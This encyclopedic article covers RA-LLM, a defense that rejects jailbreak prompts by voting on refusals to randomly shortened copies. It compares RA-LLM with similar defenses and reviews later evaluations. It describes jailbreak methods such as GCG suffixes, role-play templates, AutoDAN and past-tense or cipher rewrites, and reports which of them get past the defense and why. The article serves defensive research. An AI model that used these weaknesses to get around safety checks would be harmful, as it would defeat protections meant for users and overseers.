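# Bochuan Cao's RA-LLM defense against jailbreak attacks on language models

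## How RA-LLM checks a prompt

RA-LLM, short for Robustly Aligned LLM, protects large language models (LLMs) against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. When the model would answer a prompt, RA-LLM makes many copies of it, deletes random parts of each, and gives the copies to the model. If the model refuses too many of them, RA-LLM rejects the prompt. The method requires no retraining and no second model. Cao, Cao and colleagues introduced it in the preprint *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (18 September 2023).

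Bochuan Cao, Yuanpu Cao, Lu Lin and Jinghui Chen, all at Pennsylvania State University, wrote the paper, which credits the first two with equal contributions. They revised the preprint on 7 December 2023 and 12 June 2024, then published the paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok in August 2024.

An *aligned model* is a chat model trained to follow human preferences and refuse harmful requests. Its refusals tend to open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A jailbreak adds text to a harmful request, or wraps text around it, so that the aligned model answers anyway. The added text alone is the *adversarial prompt*.

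Cao and colleagues developed RA-LLM in response to two kinds of jailbreak. The first is generated automatically. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues described such an attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG uses a model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would change the output, to search for a suffix that makes the model comply. A typical suffix is about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of gibberish. The second kind is the handcrafted jailbreak, which people write in ordinary language, often as an elaborate role-play. It takes no computing power, and Cao and colleagues consider it more widely used.

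### The algorithm

RA-LLM relies on a model that already refuses most harmful requests when they come without an adversarial prompt.

1. The model answers the full prompt. RA-LLM then applies an *alignment check* to the answer, which means searching it for any phrase on a list of stock refusals. If one turns up, RA-LLM rejects the prompt and stops there.
2. Otherwise RA-LLM draws n random masks. Each mask picks out a share p of the prompt's tokens for deletion, so a prompt of L tokens yields a copy of (1 − p)L tokens, still in their original order. The defaults are n = 20 and p = 0.3.
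3. The model begins an answer to each shortened copy. About 10 tokens are enough, because stock refusals come at the start of an answer.
4. RA-LLM applies the same alignment check to these openings and counts the refusals.
5. If the share of refusals is greater than a threshold t, with a default of 0.2, RA-LLM rejects the prompt. If not, the user gets the answer to the full prompt from step 1.

The shortened copies therefore only cast votes. A user with a harmless question never receives an answer to a mangled version of it.

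Ideally, RA-LLM would measure the probability of a refusal across every possible deletion. But there are about 5.6 billion ways to delete 12 tokens from a 40-token prompt, which is too many to test, so RA-LLM estimates the probability from 20 random copies.

RA-LLM deletes tokens at random from both the request and the adversarial prompt, so it can expose a jailbreak only if the two differ in how well they tolerate deletion. For example, if a 20-token GCG suffix follows a 20-token request, each copy of the prompt loses 12 of its 40 tokens, on average six from each half. The suffix has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of remaining intact, and so does the request.

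Ordinary language is redundant enough that a reader can usually tell what a request is about with nearly a third of its words missing. A GCG suffix is much more fragile, because the search selected its tokens to work in combination. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could push GCG's success rate below 1%. Once the suffix stops working, the prompt is just a slightly garbled harmful request, and the aligned model refuses it.

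In theory, the argument is weaker for handcrafted jailbreaks, because they are also written in ordinary language and so have some of the same redundancy as the request. Cao and colleagues still report large drops in the success of both kinds of jailbreak.

A single shortened copy would be an unreliable test. In Cao and colleagues' GCG examples, the model refuses one copy of an attack prompt but complies with another that is missing different tokens. Deletion can also remove the word that made the request harmful. The model may then give a harmless answer, which counts as evidence that the prompt is safe. Both problems are reasons to test many copies and to reject the prompt even if the model refuses well under half of them.

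### Why one refusal is not enough

Cao and colleagues decided against setting t to zero, which would reject a prompt after a single refusal, because deletion damages harmless prompts as well. For example, "Do you like apples?" can shrink to "Do you apples?". A model may reply that it cannot answer such an unclear question, and the alignment check would count the reply as a refusal because it only looks for phrases. As a possible remedy, the researchers propose training models to open every genuine refusal with a special token. The check would then read one token per copy and would no longer count confused replies as refusals. They left this for future work.

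With n = 20 and t = 0.2, RA-LLM rejects a prompt if more than 4 of the 20 responses are refusals, so rejection takes at least five. In the appendix's version of the rule, 4 refusals are enough. Because RA-LLM draws each mask independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance of rejection under either version, and under the stricter rule of a single refusal.

| Chance that the model refuses any one copy | Rejection after 1 refusal | Rejection after 4 (appendix) | Rejection after 5 (Algorithm 1) |
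|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 58.9% | 37.0% |
| 0.05 | 64.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The bottom row shows why the threshold should be above zero. If the model refuses one in twenty damaged copies of a harmless question, a single-refusal rule would reject almost two thirds of such questions, while Algorithm 1 would reject about 1 in 400. In the top row, an attack prompt that draws refusals on half its copies hardly ever gets through. The discrepancy between the appendix and Algorithm 1 matters mainly in the middle of the table, where a prompt with a refusal chance of 0.2 per copy probably fails under one version of the rule and probably passes under the other. RA-LLM also draws new masks each time, so someone whose borderline prompt fails can send it again and may get it through.

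### What the check costs

Cao and colleagues added an early exit that stops the process as soon as the outcome is certain, so RA-LLM does not always need all 20 copies. Under the appendix's rule, if four of the first six copies draw refusals, RA-LLM rejects the prompt without running the other 14. If the first 17 copies draw no refusals, it accepts the prompt, because the last three could not bring the count to four.

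Cao and colleagues timed RA-LLM on 150 attack prompts with Vicuna and Guanaco, two open chat models with 7 billion parameters each, on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card.

| Model | Normal answer | Extra time with early exit | Extra time for all 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 20.97 s | 3.93 s | 9.26 s |
| Guanaco | 30.36 s | 3.76 s | 12.84 s |

With early exit, the overhead is about 19% for Vicuna and 12% for Guanaco. These figures somewhat understate the overhead for harmless prompts, because attack prompts draw refusals quickly and so end the check sooner. RA-LLM has to test at least 17 of the 20 copies before it can accept a harmless prompt, so the overhead is much closer to that in the last column, which is above 40%. Most traffic to a public chatbot is presumably harmless. The normal answers in this test could also run to 1,000 tokens, and with shorter answers the same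 few seconds would be a larger share of the wait.

For comparison, a perplexity filter added 1.45 seconds on Vicuna. Self-defense, which asks the model to judge whether its own finished answer is harmful, added 49.0 seconds.

The added expense differs from the added time because commercial providers charge by the token. A full run adds n times the combined price of one shortened prompt and one 10-token opening of an answer. In the data that Cao and colleagues used, the average prompt had 22.58 tokens and the average answer 275.25. At the GPT-4 prices of the time, $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, an ordinary exchange cost about 1.7 cents and the check added about 2.1 cents. The check therefore added 1.25 times the original cost, bringing the total to 2.25 times the original. At GPT-3.5 Turbo prices, it added about 1.5 times the original cost.

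Those ratios hold only for short prompts. Twenty copies at 70% of the original length add n(1 − p) = 14 times the prompt's input tokens. For a 23-token question, this is about 320 tokens, which cost just under 1 cent at the GPT-4 prices above, a little more than half the price of the average answer. A 3,000-token document with a question at the end would add 42,000 tokens. At the same prices and answer length, the check would cost about 12 times as much as the exchange it protects, and this multiple approaches 14 as prompts get longer. Cutting n reduces the cost of the check proportionally but makes the estimate of the refusal rate noisier.

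### Three defenses from the same weeks

In September 2023, the same month as the RA-LLM preprint, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter and other simple defenses in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, and Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure named erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Robey and colleagues followed with SmoothLLM on 5 October. They describe it as the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks, although the RA-LLM preprint appeared 17 days earlier.

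| Defense | Change to the prompt | Judge | Voting rule | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | None | A language model's estimate of how probable the text is | One threshold | The prompt passes unchanged, or the filter flags it | None |
| Erase-and-check | Systematic deletion of up to d tokens | A separate safety filter that reads the prompt | One "harmful" verdict is enough | A label for the prompt, harmful or safe | Covers any added text of up to d tokens, if the filter flags the bare request |
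| SmoothLLM | Random character changes in N copies | A test of whether each answer amounts to a jailbreak | Majority vote | The answer to one of the altered copies | A probability of success, if the suffix breaks after k character changes |
| RA-LLM | Random deletion of 30% of tokens in 20 copies | The protected model's own refusals | More than 20% refusals means rejection | The answer to the unchanged prompt, or a rejection | A theorem with conditions on the prompt's length and the refusal rate |

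**Perplexity filtering** is the simplest of these. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The filter averages −log p over the prompt's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives a token based on the tokens before it, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, so that the filter would flag only prompts less predictable than an ordinary request. A second version applies the same test to stretches of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold.

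The perplexity filter caught practically all gibberish suffixes because they scored so high. It also flagged about one in ten harmless instructions. Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping that many ordinary queries would be untenable and thought it more promising to pass flagged prompts to another defense. The filter's larger weakness is that handcrafted jailbreaks read as normal prose, and it stopped none of them in a comparison by Cao and colleagues. RA-LLM was meant to cover both kinds of attack, but it requires many more calls to the model.

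**Erase-and-check** resembles RA-LLM more closely, since it also deletes tokens and examines what remains, but its deletions are exhaustive. Against suffixes, the procedure removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and a safety filter inspects the full prompt and every shortened version. If someone has appended a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions must be exactly that request. So if the filter flags the request alone, the procedure is guaranteed to flag it with any such suffix attached, including suffixes from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

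The guarantee is therefore as good as the filter, and the filter's detection rate is also the certified detection rate. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by instructing the language model Llama 2 to classify prompts, and it detected 92% of the AdvBench requests. They built another by training DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and it detected all 120 of its test requests.

The drawback is the number of versions to check. For suffixes, it grows in proportion to d. If an attacker can insert a block anywhere in the prompt, the defender must also try every position, and if the attacker can scatter single tokens, the number grows exponentially with d. In that last setting, erasing up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt even with the fast classifier. Role-play scripts can run to hundreds of tokens, far more than the 30 or so that Kumar and colleagues erased in their tests, so in practice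 the certificate provides little assurance against them.

Erase-and-check can act on a single harmful verdict because its filter only has to classify text, but it still has the "apples" problem. With Llama 2 as the filter, accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when there were more versions to check, because each version was another chance for a false alarm. DistilBERT did better, probably because its training data included shortened harmless prompts labeled "safe". RA-LLM has no trained filter, so it raises its threshold instead.

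Kumar and colleagues also tried a random variant, RandEC, which checks only a sample of the shortened versions. When it checked 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of GCG-style attacks on the classifier. RandEC has no certificate, because the sample may not include the version with the attack text removed. RA-LLM lacks the same certainty because it chooses its deletions at random.

Like RA-LLM, **SmoothLLM** randomly alters many copies of a prompt and takes a vote. In each of N copies, it inserts or replaces a percentage q of the characters, or overwrites one contiguous patch. The model answers every copy in full, and a separate function judges whether each answer is a jailbreak. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that match the majority judgment.

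That last step gives honest users an answer to a prompt with typos in it, which can make the answer less accurate. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues therefore describe a variant that returns the answer to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak, which removed the loss on a test of instruction-following. The rule as printed is puzzling, because if an attack works on the unaltered prompt but fails on the altered copies, the vote also finds no jailbreak and the user receives the harmful answer. RA-LLM avoids this by rejecting the prompt unless the model answers most of the altered copies without refusing.

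SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails exactly when k or more of its characters change. Given k, the lengths of the prompt and the suffix, and q, Robey and colleagues compute the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack, then use the binomial formula to get the probability that a majority vote does. If one copy succeeds with probability 0.8, a majority vote over ten succeeds about 99.4% of the time. However, a defender cannot know k for an attack that has not happened yet, and the definition covers only suffixes, not role-play. RA-LLM's theorem assumes nothing about how fragile the adversarial prompt is, but it requires the harmful request to be long relative to that prompt.

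## What the authors proved and measured

Theorem 3.1 in the paper by Cao and colleagues gives conditions under which RA-LLM must reject a jailbreak, no matter what the adversarial prompt contains. The attacks in their experiments fall far outside those conditions, but RA-LLM still stopped most of them.

### Theorem 3.1

Suppose a harmful request has N tokens, and an attacker inserts an adversarial prompt of M tokens as a single block at the front, at the end or anywhere in between. RA-LLM keeps K = (N + M)(1 − p) tokens in each shortened copy. Let c be the chance that a copy keeps at least one adversarial token:

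c = 1 − C(N, K) / C(N + M, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all K surviving tokens come from the request and none from the adversarial prompt.

The theorem also involves a *padded request*, which is the same request with M blank tokens in place of the adversarial prompt. With enough copies, RA-LLM will reject the attack if both of these conditions hold:

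- N is at least M(1 − p)/p.
- The model refuses randomly shortened copies of the padded request with a probability above t + c, wherever the padding sits.

The first condition ensures that each copy loses at least M tokens. Otherwise deletion could never remove the whole adversarial prompt.

The proof applies the same random mask to the attack prompt and the padded request. If the mask deletes all M inserted tokens, the two shortened copies are identical, and the model is equally likely to refuse either. The copies can differ only if an inserted token survives, which happens with probability c, so the refusal rates for the two prompts differ by at most c. If the rate for the padded request is above t + c, the rate for the attack prompt is above t, and RA-LLM rejects the attack prompt.

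The guarantee depends on using enough copies. With the default of 20, an attack prompt whose refusal rate is barely above 0.2 would still get through more than half the time.

### The theorem at the default settings

Cao and colleagues give no numerical example of the theorem. The table below is a separate calculation that applies their formula to their defaults of p = 0.3 and t = 0.2.

| Adversarial tokens (M) | Shortest request allowed (N) | c | Refusal rate required (above t + c) |
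|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5 | At least 0.91 | At least 1.11, which is impossible |
| 20 | 47 | Almost exactly 1 | About 1.2, which is impossible |
| 300 | 700 | Almost exactly 1 | About 1.2, which is impossible |

A single adversarial token survives with probability 0.7, so the model must refuse more than 90% of the shortened copies of the padded request. A well-aligned model might reach this demanding rate, but the paper does not report the rate for any model.

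At the default settings, the theorem covers only adversarial prompts that are one token long. If a two-token adversarial prompt is added to a 98-token request, each copy loses 30 of the 100 tokens, and the chance of losing both adversarial tokens is (30/100) × (29/99), or about 0.09. This makes c about 0.91, so the refusal rate would have to exceed t + c, or about 1.11, which is impossible. A longer request does not help, because c never falls below 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

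With a 20-token GCG suffix, even the first condition holds only if the request has at least 47 tokens, about twice the average prompt length in the paper's cost estimate. For a request of any length, the chance that a copy loses all 20 suffix tokens is below 1 in 28 billion.

Deleting more tokens would extend the guarantee, but for a 20-token suffix t + c drops below 1 only if p is above about 0.92, and few requests would be recognizable after that much deletion. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio of binomial coefficients for a related guarantee and describes the same trade-off, in which keeping more tokens helps the model understand the prompt but makes adversarial tokens more likely to survive.

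Part of the proof follows RanMASK, an earlier method that hides random words from a text classifier and has a milder trade-off. *MaskPure* (2024) reports RanMASK's guarantees on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Hiding 40% of the words gave a median guarantee against one changed word, and hiding 90% gave a guarantee against five. Accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 91.1%, presumably because a few words are often enough to identify a topic. A chat model would have much more trouble understanding a request from a tenth of its words.

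The theorem is valid, but it does not explain RA-LLM's measured results. Nearly every shortened copy of a GCG prompt still contains part of the suffix. In the proof's worst case, the model would answer all of those copies and RA-LLM would stop almost no attacks, but in the experiments it stopped about nine in ten. This is probably because GCG suffixes are brittle, as Robey and colleagues observed.

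A guarantee for longer suffixes must assume something about this brittleness. SmoothLLM's original assumption was all-or-nothing. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) instead assumes that once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. A defender would have to estimate ε from known attacks.

### Tests on existing jailbreaks

The main experiments again tested Vicuna and Guanaco. Cao and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes that worked for 150 harmful requests from AdvBench. With and without RA-LLM, they measured the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack prompts that get an answer instead of a refusal. They measured the *benign answering rate* (BAR), the share of harmless prompts that the model still answers, on 150 random questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing search queries.

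They ran GCG in two ways. The individual attack optimized a suffix for one model and one request. The transfer attack searched for suffixes that would work across several models and requests.

For handcrafted jailbreaks, they took the five prompts that jailbreakchat.com users had rated most effective as of 12 September 2023. They combined each with 30 random AdvBench requests, making another 150 attack prompts, and added OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to the models tested.

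An appendix covers two more automated attacks that produce readable text. AutoDAN starts from a handcrafted jailbreak and improves it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the prompts and keeps the most effective ones. Tree of Attacks (TAP) uses a second language model to rewrite the prompts.

Each cell below gives the ASR without RA-LLM, then with it.

| Attack | Vicuna | Guanaco | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
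|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, individual | 98.7% → 10.7% | 96.0% → 6.7% | Not tested |
| GCG, transfer | 83.3% → 11.3% | 78.7% → 8.7% | Not tested |
| Handcrafted | 98.7% → 12.0% | 94.7% → 9.3% | 82.0% → 8.0% |
| TAP | 98.0% → 16.0% | 98.0% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| AutoDAN | 90.7% → 42.0% | 98.7% → 16.7% | Not tested |
| AutoDAN with GPT rewriting | 88.7% → 41.3% | 100.0% → 15.3% | Not tested |

According to the abstract, RA-LLM reduces attack success from nearly 100% to "around 10% or less". This matches the GCG and handcrafted results, but not those in the appendix. On Vicuna, TAP succeeded 16.0% of the time and AutoDAN 42.0%, even though the AutoDAN test allowed 20 generated tokens instead of the usual 10. AutoDAN's prompts are readable, so they may keep working with some words missing. But readability can't be the whole explanation, because RA-LLM did much better against AutoDAN on Guanaco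 and against handcrafted prompts on both models.

The high starting rates for individual GCG are partly due to the researchers keeping only requests for which GCG had already found a working suffix, so they do not estimate how often GCG succeeds in general. The samples are also fairly small. Vicuna's 10.7% is 16 successes out of 150, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 17%. The handcrafted test is narrower than its 150 prompts suggest because they came from only five templates, and the paper does not give results for each template.

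An attack counted as successful if the model gave a "meaningful response" without a typical refusal, but the paper describes no test of whether a response was meaningful or harmful. A confused or useless reply could therefore count as a success, which would inflate the attack success rate both with and without RA-LLM.

RA-LLM had little effect on harmless questions. BAR fell from 99.3% to 98.7% on Vicuna, a difference of one question in 150, and from 95.3% to 92.0% on Guanaco, a difference of five. On GPT-3.5 Turbo it stayed at 99.3%. But the questions were search queries, which are an easy test because few of them resemble harmful requests. A harmless question that does, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", is probably more likely to be refused once RA-LLM removes a few words.

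The researchers also tested RA-LLM against a version of GCG that searches for a prompt to make the model produce one specific harmful sentence. They note that this does not really fit the kind of attack RA-LLM was built for. On Vicuna, RA-LLM reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 0%.

### Changing the settings

Cao and colleagues varied p, t and n one at a time, using GCG attacks on Vicuna.

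The authors tested values of p, the share of tokens dropped, from 0.2 to 0.4. Dropping more tokens stopped more attacks but made RA-LLM reject many more harmless questions.

**Threshold (t).** They tried values from 0 to 0.4 and found a similar trade-off. RA-LLM rejected more harmless questions when t was very low and let more attacks through when it was high. In a separate test, raising t from 0.2 to 0.35 brought BAR back to its undefended level but increased ASR from 10.7% to 15.3%. That meant RA-LLM answered one more of the 150 harmless questions and let through seven more of the 150 attacks.

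That test also indicates how brittle the suffixes were. At t = 0.35, Algorithm 1 requires eight refusals out of 20 instead of five, and RA-LLM still stopped 127 of the 150 attacks. For most of these prompts, the model must have refused a large share of the copies, even though nearly all the copies still contained adversarial tokens.

**Number of copies (n).** They tested 5 to 20 copies. With 10 or 15, BAR stayed close to 100% and ASR remained relatively low, so they suggest using fewer copies to save money. A binomial calculation also supports this. If the model has a 50% chance of refusing each copy of an attack prompt, RA-LLM rejects the prompt 99.4% of the time with 20 copies, 94.5% with 10, and 81% with five.

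### Comparison with two other defenses

Cao and colleagues compared RA-LLM with a perplexity filter and with Self Defense, which used either the attacked model or GPT-3.5 to judge the finished answers. Each cell gives the result for Vicuna, then Guanaco.

| Defense | ASR, individual GCG | ASR, handcrafted | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% / 96.0% | 98.7% / 94.7% | 99.3% / 95.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 98.0% / 100% |
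| Self Defense, own model | 22.7% / 52.0% | Not reported | 68.7% / 41.3% |
| Self Defense, GPT-3.5 | 8.0% / 8.7% | Not reported | 90.0% / 87.3% |
| RA-LLM | 10.7% / 6.7% | 12.0% / 9.3% | 98.7% / 92.0% |

The perplexity filter was better than RA-LLM at stopping GCG, but it stopped no handcrafted prompts. Its figures are not quite comparable with the others. Several of its rates are higher than those of the undefended model, even though a filter cannot make a model answer more often, so the figures presumably count every prompt that passed the filter, whether or not the model answered it. If so, the filter's BAR of 100% on Guanaco does not mean that users would have received more answers than with RA-LLM.

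Self Defense worked poorly when the small models judged their own answers. They often labeled harmless answers as harmful, and sometimes they ignored the question or continued the previous text. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, Self Defense stopped about as many GCG attacks as RA-LLM did, but it blocked more harmless answers. Unlike RA-LLM, this setup also needs access to a stronger model.

### Attacks designed with RA-LLM in mind

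All the attacks so far were *static*, meaning the researchers prepared them against the undefended model and then replayed them against RA-LLM. Cao and colleagues also tried three *adaptive* attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind from the start.

The first attack repeated the adversarial prompt several times to make random deletion less likely to disable all of it. With RA-LLM in place, ASR was 11% without repetition and between 3% and 6% with two, three or five repetitions. But repetition also weakened the attack, reducing ASR on the undefended model from 100% to 46%, 34% and 31%. As a share of the attacks that still worked on the undefended model, RA-LLM let through 10% to 18%, no better than the 11% it let through without repetition.

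In the second test, the researchers ran AutoDAN and TAP directly against the defended model, and neither found a working jailbreak. In the third, they added random deletion to GCG's search on Vicuna. GCG is designed to minimize the loss, a measure of how far the model is from complying, but the loss stayed near its starting value. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks able to survive deletion are hard to find, and that the loss is an unreliable guide when each step deletes different tokens.

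These failures are weak evidence that RA-LLM is robust. The static versions of AutoDAN and TAP had succeeded between 12.7% and 42.0% of the time against the same defense. An adaptive attacker could always fall back on those prompts, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one. A result of 0% suggests that the search broke down. This fits the researchers' explanation that RA-LLM returns the same fixed refusal to every prompt it rejects, so the search gets no feedback about which rejected prompts came closer to working.

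Randomness had caused a similar problem in research on text classifiers. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) examined a classifier that hides random words and estimates its prediction from one or more masked copies of the text. The classifier became more vulnerable to attacks as it used more copies. The paper concludes that most of the apparent robustness came from "attack obfuscation". The noise had hindered the attacker, and averaging over more copies reduced that noise.

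Cao and colleagues also considered an attack that would optimize against RA-LLM's full check. They estimated that each step would take about 20 times as much computation, which might deter some attackers. They did not run the attack, so their work does not show whether it would succeed.

### Limitations stated in the paper

Cao and colleagues list two limitations. Random dropping still prevents some harmless prompts from being answered, as on Guanaco, and they suggest looking for better ways to choose which tokens to drop. They also did not test extreme cases, such as particularly long or short adversarial prompts.

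## How RA-LLM fared in tests by others

Other researchers have mostly used RA-LLM as a baseline for comparison when testing new attacks or defenses. Most of the independent evidence therefore comes from papers about other methods, and these papers do not always report their settings.

In an early study, *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine attacks and seven defenses on Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 29 defenses, including RA-LLM, against 19 attacks on Vicuna.

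Researchers still used RA-LLM as a baseline in 2026. In March, Wang and Jia used it in *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) to test a method for explaining why a defense rejects a prompt. Like Cao, they work at Pennsylvania State University, so their test is not fully independent. In April, *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) used it as one of two defenses against an attack on AI agents. In May, *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with its own new defense and five others.

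### Gibberish suffixes and readable attacks

Several of these studies ran GCG and AutoDAN against Vicuna, as Cao and colleagues had. Each cell below gives the attack success rate without RA-LLM, then with it.

| Test on Vicuna | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 98.7% → 10.7% | 90.7% → 42.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 100% → 9.7% | 100% → 60.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 58% → 2% | 50% → 15% |
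| Wang and Jia | 100% → 1% | 100% → 10% |
| Li and colleagues, HarmBench requests | 66.9% → 18.8% | 67.2% → 48.8% |
| Li and colleagues, AdvBench requests | 92.5% → 45.8% | 86.7% → 72.5% |

Two rows start at 100% because the researchers used only prompts that had already jailbroken the undefended model. HarmBench, like AdvBench, is a standard set of harmful requests.

In every row, RA-LLM stopped a larger share of GCG prompts than of AutoDAN prompts, as one would expect if it works mainly by breaking brittle suffixes. In the test by Xu and colleagues, 12 of 124 GCG prompts got through, which is very close to the original result. On Llama 2, none of their 54 GCG prompts did. The last row is an outlier, with RA-LLM letting through more than four times as many GCG prompts as in the original test, although the requests came from the same source.

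Across all their attacks, Xu and colleagues found much weaker protection than the GCG figures suggest.

| Model | Attack prompts that got past RA-LLM | Attack prompts that got past SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 38.1% | 33.9% |
| Vicuna | 40.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.0% | 64.6% |

These are simple averages over the attacks, so on GPT-3.5 an attack with 13 prompts counts as much as one with 5,000. The Llama 2 average also includes a zero for an attack that had produced no working prompts. Pooling all the prompts gives 24.5%, 38.0% and 25.6% for RA-LLM, and 20.7%, 61.1% and 49.6% for SmoothLLM. This makes RA-LLM look better, but doesn't change which of the two defenses does better on each model. Bergeron, a defense that uses a second language model to check the first, did better than both, with simple averages of 10.8%, 29.1% and 16.9%.

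Handcrafted jailbreaks account for much of the gap between these results and the original ones. Cao and colleagues used five templates, and RA-LLM let through about 10% of the resulting prompts. Xu and colleagues used nearly 80, and RA-LLM let through 41.8% of the resulting prompts on Vicuna, 15.2% on GPT-3.5 and 57.9% on Llama 2. The five templates were probably too narrow a sample of handcrafted jailbreaks.

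The results from Chen and colleagues are much more favorable. Their published figures for the 19 attacks average to a 13% success rate against RA-LLM, the lowest of the 29 defenses. The average is 23% for SmoothLLM and 51% for Vicuna with no defense. But this comparison covers only attack prompts, so a defense that rejected every prompt would rank first.

RA-LLM was weak against some attacks in their tests. One attack rewrites a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something. RA-LLM reduced its success rate only from 54% to 35%, although none of the other 28 defenses did better. An attack that puts the request into a cipher succeeded 17% of the time both with and without RA-LLM. Both attacks disguise the request itself, so there is no separate adversarial prompt for random dropping to break, and a shortened copy is no easier to recognize as harmful than the full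 prompt. LAA, which combines a template with a random search, still succeeded 52% of the time, down from 72% without RA-LLM.

Papers that introduce new attacks report that between 2.5% (VERA, 2025) and 68% (GRAF, 2025) of prompts got past RA-LLM. GRAF ran RA-LLM with only five copies, and the papers' settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Stricter settings and the words behind a rejection

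The low figures from Wang and Jia come from a much stricter version of RA-LLM. They dropped 40% of the words in each copy of a prompt, used 500 copies instead of 20, and rejected the prompt if the model refused more than 10% of the copies. DAN, a handcrafted role-play jailbreak, still succeeded 32% of the time. Wang and Jia were testing their explanations rather than the defense, and they give no rejection rate for harmless prompts. That rate could be high with such a low threshold. The check would also take about 25 times as much computation as with 20 copies.

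Their method estimates how much each word contributed to a rejection. For each word, it calculates the share of refusals among the copies that kept that word, and a higher share gives the word a higher score. Because RA-LLM has already generated and judged the copies, the extra calculation took only a few hundredths of a second in their tests on text classifiers.

Wang and Jia then checked whether the top-scoring words came from the harmful request. Of the ten highest-scoring words in each rejected prompt, an average of 66% came from the request for GCG, 43% for AutoDAN and 38% for DAN. This is some evidence for Cao and colleagues' explanation, at least for GCG, because the model seems to refuse when enough of the request remains. The lower figures for AutoDAN and DAN are harder to interpret because those prompts contain many more words outside the request, so ten words chosen at random would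 also include fewer from it.

Cao and colleagues did not test very long adversarial prompts. Wang and Jia tested RA-LLM on GPT-3.5 Turbo against two attacks with long prompts, JAM and AIR. JAM's prompts average 372 words. To keep the computation manageable, they deleted text in 10-word blocks, removed 80% of the blocks and used 200 copies of each prompt. JAM succeeded 2% of the time and AIR 10%. So RA-LLM can stop at least some long jailbreaks, though with settings far from the defaults.

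### An implausible result on Llama 3

Li and colleagues ran five static attacks on four open models, using 320 HarmBench requests. PAIR, like TAP, has a second language model rewrite the prompt, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of jailbreak strategies as it runs. Each cell again shows the success rate without RA-LLM, then with it.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
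| Qwen 7B | 59.1% → 27.8% | 50.9% → 38.8% | 41.9% → 26.3% | 44.7% → 28.1% | 39.7% → 15.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1% → 5.3% | 5.0% → 46.3% | 26.6% → 8.8% | 14.1% → 4.7% | 43.4% → 7.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 66.9% → 18.8% | 67.2% → 48.8% | 53.8% → 25.9% | 50.9% → 26.3% | 40.0% → 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.1% → 26.6% | 72.5% → 58.1% | 52.2% → 34.4% | 58.8% → 36.9% | 45.9% → 19.1% |

RA-LLM reduced the attack success rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of attack and model. The exception was AutoDAN on Llama 3, where the rate rose from 5.0% to 46.3%, and from 0% to 66.7% on AdvBench.

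The published algorithm can only turn answers into refusals, so it cannot cause this increase. Random variation between runs might add a few points, but not 41. The implementation or the scoring must have differed between the two runs.

The problem is probably not specific to RA-LLM. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3 rose under six of the seven defenses, including Self Defense, which, like RA-LLM, only blocks answers. In the same results, Self Defend, which uses a second model to screen requests, appears to raise PAIR's success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2.2% to 46.3%. Different chat formats in the defended and undefended runs could explain these increases.

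Another possible explanation is that the tested version of RA-LLM returned answers to shortened prompts. Answering altered prompts can make more attacks succeed. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that SmoothLLM increased successful attacks on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 24 to 38 in 100. The paper suggests that the added noise can make a weakly aligned model answer a borderline request it would otherwise refuse. Li and colleagues' description of RA-LLM mentions deleting tokens but not the vote on refusals, which would fit this explanation. But they link to the original code, and returning answers to shortened prompts would not explain the rise under Self Defense.

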